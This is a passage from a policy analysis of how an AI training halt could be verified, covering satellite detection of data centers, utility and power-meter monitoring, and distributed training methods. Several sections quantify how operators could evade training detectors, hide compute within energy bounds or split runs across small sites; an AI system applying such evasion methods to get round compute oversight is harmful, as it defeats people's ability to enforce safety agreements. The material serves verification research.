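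The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the power by what each chip draws, including its share of the server's power. If it doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 MW. Most sites can't be checked this precisely. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

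Permits help narrow the range. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Estimating a data center's power from its visible cooling equipment can produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are hard to assess this way because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

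Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. FAS replies that images are good for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support FAS on large sites, but the estimates' error, a factor of 1.4, could hide substantial cheating. If a party declared 100,000 H100e at a site and installed 130,000, the difference would be within that error.

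### How much Epoch AI has located

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI chips, a figure that dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI then expanded its search. Its *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

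Epoch AI's estimate of its survey's coverage is higher than the third of the world's stock implied by the survey's total power, partly because it measures coverage against installed chips. If about 10 million of the world's 50 million H100e are not yet installed, the roughly 16 million at the surveyed sites would be 40% of the 40 million that are.

These percentages do not measure how much a serious search could find. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites, and the 96 it now covers average 157 MW of computing equipment each. Most are in the United States, and the survey leaves out nearly all data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, while a government could use its own satellites and demand records from companies.

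The survey also makes detection look easier than it would be during a halt, because owners seldom try to hide their data centers. Epoch AI often learns of a site from a news report or company announcement and then looks for it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county for cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without such leads.

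### One classifier and the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a university cluster.

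Those four were the only sites below 10 MW, so the sample provides no evidence about the range between 3.2 and 10 MW. A perfect score on larger sites is stronger evidence when more of them are tested, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If Clymer tested ten large sites and the program found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, it could be no higher than about 3%.

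The test also used data centers whose locations were already known, and hidden ones may look quite different. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities.

Recognising a data center in a chosen image is also easier than searching a whole country. FAS calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", because it would need a great many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program is a step towards searching a whole country, but the published result does not show that such a search would work.

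### How the signs fade as sites shrink

A better reason to expect detection to become difficult somewhere near 10 MW is that the cooling equipment changes. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this change across four sizes of site.

A site with 100,000 H100e gives off about 100 MW of heat. FAS classes data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW as "hyperscale", and their halls and cooling plant are large enough to see clearly in public satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the huge chillers at such sites are hard to hide.

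At 10,000 H100e, a data center gives off about 10 MW of heat and still needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. It can fit in a building with a footprint of about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of the others. That 3% is still a large number of buildings, since there are several million in total, but most of their towers are probably compact rooftop units. A data center of this size would have tall towers on the ground.

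A data center with 1,000 H100e is too small for cooling towers to make economic sense, since operators seldom choose them below 5 to 10 MW. It would use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also stand beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with two to six ordinary air-conditioning units. About 43% of American commercial buildings have equipment of that kind.

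The times in the table assume 40% utilisation and one site working alone.

| Site (H100e) | Heat output | Visible in satellite images if nobody hides it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Visible, but hard to tell from other buildings | 1 month | 40 years |
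| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 400 years |

A data center too small to stand out in satellite images could exceed the strictest proposed training limit, 10^24 FLOP, within a month. On its own, it would take decades to match the largest publicly estimated training run as of September 2025. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for stopping a frontier project at a single site than for enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limit. Linking many small sites could make frontier training harder to detect, if training across them works well enough.

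How much heat a data center gives off for a given amount of computing power also depends on its chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has about 1,180 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment. Huawei's campus at Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. A Chinese holdout that had only chips like those at Horinger would need about two and a half times as much cooling for the same computing power, so its sites would be easier to spot.

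### False alarms

A search that finds every hidden data center can still fail if it produces too many false alarms to inspect quickly. Suppose enforcers screen 50,000 buildings in a country, five of which contain a hidden data center, and their software flags all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The 1% is an assumption, since Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for Clymer's program. Inspectors would get a list of about 505 buildings, about 500 of them harmless. At one visit a day, checking them all would take more than 16 months.

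To find sites of 1,000 H100e, the enforcers would have to screen far more buildings, and the software would probably make more mistakes. Even if its error rate stayed at 1%, a million candidates would produce 10,000 false alarms.

A second, independent check, such as sharper images, ownership records or electricity data, might clear 95% of the harmless buildings, leaving 25 of the original 500. But each extra check might also clear a building that contains hidden chips.

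Some of the flagged buildings would be real data centers doing permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, probably an undercount, and many of these had nothing to do with AI. Checking the cooling equipment can rule out some sites. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI ruled out one of the three zones because it had too little cooling for AI work. Inspectors would have to look inside the remaining buildings or check the owners' records.

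A government could afford the images. FAS gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one complete set for China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $140 million. Analysing the images is more work than buying them. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps solar and wind farms, cites an earlier project that processed 550 terabytes of images to find the world's solar installations, and adds that removing false alarms takes considerable effort. Small data centers are harder to recognise from above than solar panels, which have to face the sky.

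### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten's size limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think enforcers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden, if their operators keep the secret well.

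Koopmanschap and Barten's only upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster is the number of missing chips, which they put at about a million. That bound is very loose. Colossus 2, the most powerful data center that Epoch AI knows of, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips. Concealing a site that size would mean hiding nearly a gigawatt of cooling.

Hiding a data center generally means moving or disguising the features that analysts look for, which takes money and time and involves more people who could reveal the site. The site must still release its heat, and satellites may have recorded its construction. Image providers keep archives, so analysts who receive a tip can check images from several years earlier for signs of digging.

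A government could hide a data center more easily by building it before the halt. In 2026, a new site can pass as one more commercial data center in a building boom. If the halt also stopped chip production, few companies would have a reason to build large new data centers, so a new one would attract attention.

Other sensors add little to a wide search. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling machinery, but only if someone places them near an already suspected site. Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction. Intercepting communications may not help much either, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

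### Inspectors, suppliers and informants

Other sources of information can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance, and gives a historical precedent and possible evasion methods for each. Its list and the one by Baker and colleagues both include satellite images, inspections and whistleblower protections.

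Supplier records can help inspectors find data centers because these sites need many specialised parts besides chips. If a manufacturer has delivered large chillers and generators to an address with no known data center, inspectors have a reason to look there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' private documents as well as their public statements. The records are less useful for finding small sites, which use the same chiller models as hospitals.

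In a challenge inspection, enforcers ask to visit a suspicious building that a party has not declared. They need enough evidence to justify the request, which images or an informant could provide. The party might try to remove the chips before the visit. At eight to a server, 10,000 H100s would fill 1,250 servers, which a team with trucks could probably move in a few days. The cooling plant and substation would take longer to remove, so a delayed inspection might still find an empty, undeclared data center.

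Inspectors also have to look for extra chips at declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several places to hide them, including secret rooms and parts of the building that supposedly contain no chips. Staff could also move chips from room to room ahead of inspectors. To counter this, inspectors could obtain the building's plans and check the whole building against them. Rules could also require sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that operators cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors ask to see.

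Whistleblowers are most likely to expose large projects, because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.5% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. A site known to 200 people would then have a 63% chance of exposure each year, and one known to 20 people about 10%. The 0.5% is invented for illustration. A state could lower the real chance by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, while a halt agreement could raise it by offering rewards and asylum.

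Intelligence agencies would combine all of this with spies and intercepted messages, but outsiders can hardly judge how well they would do. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise note that outsiders can hardly judge how small a hidden site agencies could find. There is therefore little public evidence for the yearly chance of detection, which partly determines how long a halt could last.

Many of these methods depend on consent, which a holdout would not give.

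| Method | Against a party that cheats | Against a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Available | Available |
| Aircraft and drones | Available if the agreement allows flights | Only covertly, since the holdout controls its airspace |
| Supplier records | Available | Only from suppliers in cooperating countries |
| Electricity records | Available if utilities cooperate | Probably unavailable |
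| Challenge inspections | Available if the agreement provides for them | Unavailable |
| Whistleblowers | Available, with legal protection | Only people who defect or send information out |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Available | Available, but with no inspectors to confirm the findings |

The missing methods matter less than they appear to in the table, because a holdout can build openly. Outsiders have counted the buildings at Horinger, for example, and estimated its computing power without Chinese help. A holdout that feared sabotage or attack would have more reason to hide its sites, and the coalition would then have to rely on satellites, foreign suppliers and spies alone.

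### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips instead of searching for data centers is stronger for smaller sites. Satellite images become nearly useless at some size between a giant hall and a shipping container, but a chip's serial number is equally useful in either. Chip tracking also covers sites that already look like legitimate data centers.

However, a search for buildings could find unregistered chips even without a record of their sale. It could also expose large false declarations, such as an owner reporting only 30,000 H100e at a site with cooling for 100,000.

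The two approaches also make each other easier. If an audit identifies the last known holder of each missing chip, inspectors can start with that company's buildings instead of a whole country. When inspectors find an undeclared site, they get serial numbers and a supplier to investigate, which may lead to other sites. FAS recommends combining satellite images with other sources, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. Enforcers of a halt would still have to put chip tracking first, because no amount of spending on satellite images would let them find small sites.

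Searching for buildings makes a large hidden stock of chips harder to use. If a government put 500,000 hidden H100e, about 1% of the world's stock, at one site, the site would need more than 400 MW, nearly as much as the fifth-largest data center in Epoch AI's survey. If it spread them over 500 sites of 1,000 each, satellites would probably miss most of the sites. But the government would have to equip and staff all 500, and one careless supplier or unhappy technician could lead inspectors to the other sites.

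## Power-draw evidence: finding hidden sites and recognising training at declared ones

A hidden data center that looks ordinary from above still needs electricity, so enforcers could search for it in utility records, though these help mainly with large sites. A halt might let owners of declared sites keep serving existing models, and enforcers could put power meters on those sites to check that nobody is training a new one. Meters have worked well in laboratory tests and simulations, but nobody has shown that they work on a real site with 100,000 chips.

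### What electricity records can reveal

AI chips usually run day and night, so a data center, unlike most commercial buildings, draws almost as much power at 3 a.m. as at noon. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how analysts could search utility records for large, continuous, flat loads. This is difficult because many other customers have flat loads too. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement for a site that nobody is trying to hide.

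| Site (H100e) | Continuous load | Other customers with similar loads | Do records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital campuses | Partly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration | Partly |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses that run refrigeration or equipment around the clock, of which the United States has millions | No |

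Koopmanschap and Barten think the records would work well for a site of 100,000 H100e, which draws about 100 MW. Even at that size, some other customers look similar in the records. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest can draw 500 MW.

If utilities cooperate, the search becomes much more useful because their records connect each load to an address. A site with 10,000 H100e in a building of about 2,000 square metres uses roughly 5,000 watts per square metre, which is more than any office or shop needs. Analysts could compare each customer's consumption with its floor area and stated business, and send inspectors to customers whose consumption doesn't match. But a government that was cheating could order its utilities to falsify the records.

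An owner that generates its own power doesn't appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly easy way to hide a site of any size, and they warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make on-site generation normal. They expect utility records to help only partly in finding a hidden site of 100,000 H100e, and not at all in finding one of 10,000 or below. But generators leave other evidence. A 10 MW site running on diesel would burn roughly 60,000 litres a day, about two tanker trucks' worth, and aerial photographs revealed xAI's extra gas turbines in Memphis.

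### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centers to disclose both their electricity consumption and the number of AI processors they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) confirms the plan. The government expects to put a data-center bill before Parliament in 2027, and the disclosure rule would cover only chips under US export controls.

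The plan responds to smuggling. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Power data could expose this, because a site that reports 10,000 chips but draws almost no electricity either has not installed them or no longer has them.

Power data cannot give an exact chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000 watts, and that neither always draws its rated power. Chips that draw 10 MW at full power could be about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The B200s would provide about 22,700 H100e of computing power, 60% more than the H100s for the same electricity.

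Malaysia also lacks the chip records that it would compare with the power data, which can help check a chip registry but can't replace one. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the country has controlled exports of these chips since July 2025. Yet The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of buyers.

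### Why training has a rhythm

When developers train a large model, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next batch until the exchange is finished. Chips draw more power while calculating than while communicating. Because they all switch between the two together, the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

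When a site serves users, its power draw also fluctuates, but not at one steady frequency. Requests arrive at random times and vary in length, and the software adds and removes them at every step.

### Detecting the rhythm with a site's power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated power recordings. They based their model of training on published measurements, which suggest that calculation takes 55% to 80% of each cycle and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. They designed the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

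Each simulated site had one main job, either training or inference, that accounted for 90% of the peak computing load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which train existing models further, shared the rest. The detector had to identify whether the main job was training or inference. The simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. In the simulations, a simple test for one fixed frequency found 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

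Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracking method from sonar. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = average over frames of (strength of the signal − penalty for changing frequency)

A training run produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so it scores well. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path joining them has to change frequency too often to score well.

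The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings would trigger it. The detector then found every training run at drifts of up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% at the largest drift they tried. With a test every five minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each meter, so they also combined the results over a whole day. This reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days.

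Detection becomes unreliable under several conditions:

- **The meter is too slow.** It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary billing meters are far slower than that.
- **The site's electrical equipment filters out the rhythm.** When the simulated equipment strongly suppressed frequencies near the middle of the usual range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. If a site uses batteries to smooth its load, the meter has to measure the power before they smooth it.
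- **Permitted work has a rhythm of its own.** Processing large batches of text with an existing model can look like training, and so can some power-control hardware. Both could cause false alarms.
- **The halt permits some training.** The detector would pick up legal runs too, and it cannot tell how large a run is. This problem would arise under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which allows some further training of existing models.
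- **Training does not proceed in regular steps.** The simulations cover only conventional training. Reinforcement learning might be harder to recognise, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do in inference.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise training, at 46 settings. In 43 of these, the detector still found at least 95% of the training. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, and 13% of the runs that used it escaped detection for a full day. Monitoring for longer would not help much, because the evidence did not build up at all in 25 of the 200 simulated runs.

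That disguise also made training less efficient. In an experiment on a single Nvidia A100 chip, a small language model needed 93% more computing to learn as much as it did without the disguise, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings. With a 93% penalty, a declared site with 100,000 H100e would take about nine months instead of five to match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

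### Sensors closer to the chips

A site-wide meter measures the combined power of many chips, while a sensor on a single chip can pick up much finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference.

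Owners would not need extra sensors if inspectors could rely on the chips' own readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second on nine models of chip, with up to eight chips working together. But the owner controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so the method needs security hardware to protect them.

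Both of these methods learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work on one H200 and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. Inspectors can tell when the recordings leave out some permitted work, because the monitor raises constant alarms. But if the recordings include training, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with known training reveals some of these failures but not all, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely.

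| Study | What the researchers measured | Result without disguises | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | 96% to 100% of training found | 27% of five-minute recordings; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 97% accuracy in telling training, inference and other work apart | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule for the power dip |
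| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43% to 87% |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | At least 99.9% of training found | At least 99.9%, but nobody designed a disguise against this monitor |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different workloads and disguises.

### How much computing the electricity could hide

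Recognising training is only part of the job if a halt allows small runs and forbids large ones. Inspectors would then need to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked whether a site's total energy use could tell them. The basic relation is simple:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The meter measures only the total electricity used. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. The same amount of electricity can therefore power many low-energy operations or far fewer high-energy ones.

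The researchers assumed that the declared work took place and calculated the most extra work that could go unnoticed. The next table gives that limit as a share of the chip's capacity. Each row adds one piece of information to those in the rows above.

| What inspectors know | Hidden work they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
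| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model computations the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use simpler numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. These are worst cases, and a real operator might not reach them. In a test on a chip, the researchers ran hidden arithmetic equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. That arithmetic was filler and did not train a model.

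Lowering the limit even to 34% requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for observing it independently is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%. If a 5.9% limit applied to a site with 100,000 H100e, which nobody has tested, it would still allow 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations a year. At that rate, hidden work would exceed the ban's 10^24 FLOP threshold in two days and match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than three years.

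The rhythm detector would probably flag a single large run of this kind at a site where all training was banned. If the halt permitted some training, an alarm could come from a permitted run, and energy totals are too imprecise to distinguish permitted runs from prohibited ones. A ban on all training at monitored sites would therefore be easier to enforce than a size limit.

### From one chip to 100,000

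Training could be easier to recognise from the power draw of a large site than from that of a single chip. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, because a chip working alone has no other chips to exchange results with. When many chips work in step, their power swings add up, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. But the evidence for this at a site's meter comes from modelling. The researchers plan to test the detector on real training across many chips but do not yet have the equipment.

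False alarms, however, increase with the number of sensors. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is a weak basis for a rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training, which at the same site would mean about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged in each round of checks. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips and over longer periods, and none of these experiments shows how well that would work at a site that large.

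Laboratory tests also provide little evidence of how well detection would work against an operator who keeps adapting. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier. The new disguises often worked at first, but the classifier caught them all after retraining on examples. When they designed disguises with full knowledge of the classifier, it missed up to 94% of the training until they retrained it. A cheating government would not supply examples of its disguises. Enforcers could keep their detection methods secret and use several kinds of sensor at once, but they could not measure how much they were still missing.

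### Switching chips off or letting them run

An enforcer can avoid most of these problems by having the chips switched off. A working site with 100,000 H100e draws about 100 MW, but the same site draws almost nothing when its chips have no power. If someone turned on a tenth of the chips, even the simplest meter would clearly show the extra 10 MW, whereas at a working site the same increase could be mistaken for heavier normal use. The cooling fans would also have to restart.

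The rule has to require that chips be disconnected, not just idle. An idle A100 draws between 63 and 96 watts, so 100,000 idle chips would draw 6 to 10 MW, which could mask the power use of thousands of working ones.

The difference matters more the longer a halt lasts. Suppose a halt let the United States and China run existing models on the roughly 41 million H100e they could declare, and monitors missed training on 1% of those chips. Those 410,000 H100e could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a violator could get the same result two years later with a ninth as many chips, or 0.11% of the declared stock. Monitors would therefore have to keep improving to offer the same protection, whereas a disconnected chip does no training however good the algorithms become.

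Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring. They argue that because inspectors check each chip individually, the checks do not become weaker when a violation needs fewer chips. This is true of a sensor that reliably recognises training on one chip, but less true of a meter for a whole site, where a smaller run makes up less of the signal. They still keep complete shutdown as a last resort.

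Switching chips off adds little to the breakout time of a party that openly leaves the agreement, since it only has to reconnect the power. A holdout would not accept meters or shutdowns, so neither helps against it.

A shutdown would also take away AI services that people and businesses already use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be more willing to join a halt that lets permitted work continue. A compromise would be to allow inference at a few closely monitored sites and disconnect the chips everywhere else. If the permitted sites held 1 million H100e instead of 41 million, monitoring that missed 1% would leave a violator with 10,000 H100e, which would need more than twenty years to reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

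## Distributed training runs and simulations: whether many small sites can replace one large one

Satellite images and electricity records cannot reliably identify a site with a few hundred chips, so a violator has a strong reason to train one model across many such sites. Engineers have already trained mid-sized models this way over ordinary internet connections. Published evidence suggests that very small sites could cheaply exceed a strict training threshold but could not match a frontier run of 2026. Sites of about 1,000 H100e would be more dangerous, but there is less evidence about them.

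### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every batch of data, which can happen several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. These results are gradients, the changes that each group of chips has calculated for every parameter, and each gradient is as large as the model. Adding chips to a run increases the data that has to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this would make runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient if they had to finish within three months.

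Data centers carry this traffic on links of 400 gigabits per second or more. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One exchange of gradients would take

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

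DeepSeek needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would have lasted some 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site keeps its own copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it alone for a number of steps, H. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved:

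average change = sum over all sites of (parameters H steps ago − parameters now) ÷ number of sites

Every site applies this average to the shared model and starts again. The method adds momentum, which gives more weight to changes that keep pointing the same way and produces much better models than plain averaging. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of after every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. The original experiments used values of H up to 500 with only a small loss in quality.

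Later versions cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips do not have to stop and the connection never has to carry everything at once. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. It uses 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, instead of 32 bits for every value:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times less data.

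Each site stores the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round, so little information is lost.

One slow or broken site can still hold up all the others in these methods. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* proposes letting the sites agree only approximately, but tests this only on models of up to about a billion parameters. In Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, a coordinator merges whatever updates have arrived without waiting for the rest.

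### What distribution costs

The largest loss comes from averaging. Replicas that train alone on different data diverge, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Rahman compares this to two hikers descending parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of a hill.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI finds that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site to achieve the same result. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

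Very small sites also limit the size of the model, because each site has to hold a full copy in memory. Any amount of compute has a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. An operator who cannot enlarge the model has to spend extra compute on more text, which helps less and less. Splitting one model across several sites avoids the memory limit but requires much more communication.

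### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over the internet. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200s. A scoring system chose up to 20 contributions in each round, with an average of 16.9.

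Participants trained alone for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The 70-second exchange is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same paper. After 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the stated 110 megabits per second, even before downloading the other updates. The stated speed may apply to each chip rather than each group of eight, in which case the run is weaker evidence for training over slow connections than it seems.

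Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama 2 led by 84.3% to 80.6%. The two teams used different data and training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distributing the training.

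But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth of the compute in the largest publicly estimated run of September 2025. It also used less than half of the 10^24 FLOP threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so no published internet run has yet exceeded even the strictest proposed limit. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100e, so every participant would have slightly exceeded the draft agreement's 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites.

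Covenant-72B still held the record for parameters in July 2026, according to Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). The article also reports that in June the training network Pluralis ran an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed processors, including gaming cards.

Google's experiments are smaller but better controlled. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divided chips into eight independent groups and trained models of up to 9 billion parameters. These matched ordinarily trained models on tests of text and images. The paper also simulated hardware failures at the rate expected with 1.2 million chips, though its real experiments used only thousands. In the simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training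 that can drop failed chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Internet training is growing fast from this low base. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute in frontier training has recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen in the 2020s, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

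That reason for doubt does not apply to a government with a hidden stock, because it already owns the chips. The technical losses are its only obstacle.

### Large linked sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by big cloud companies, which link several large data centers because no single location can supply enough electricity.

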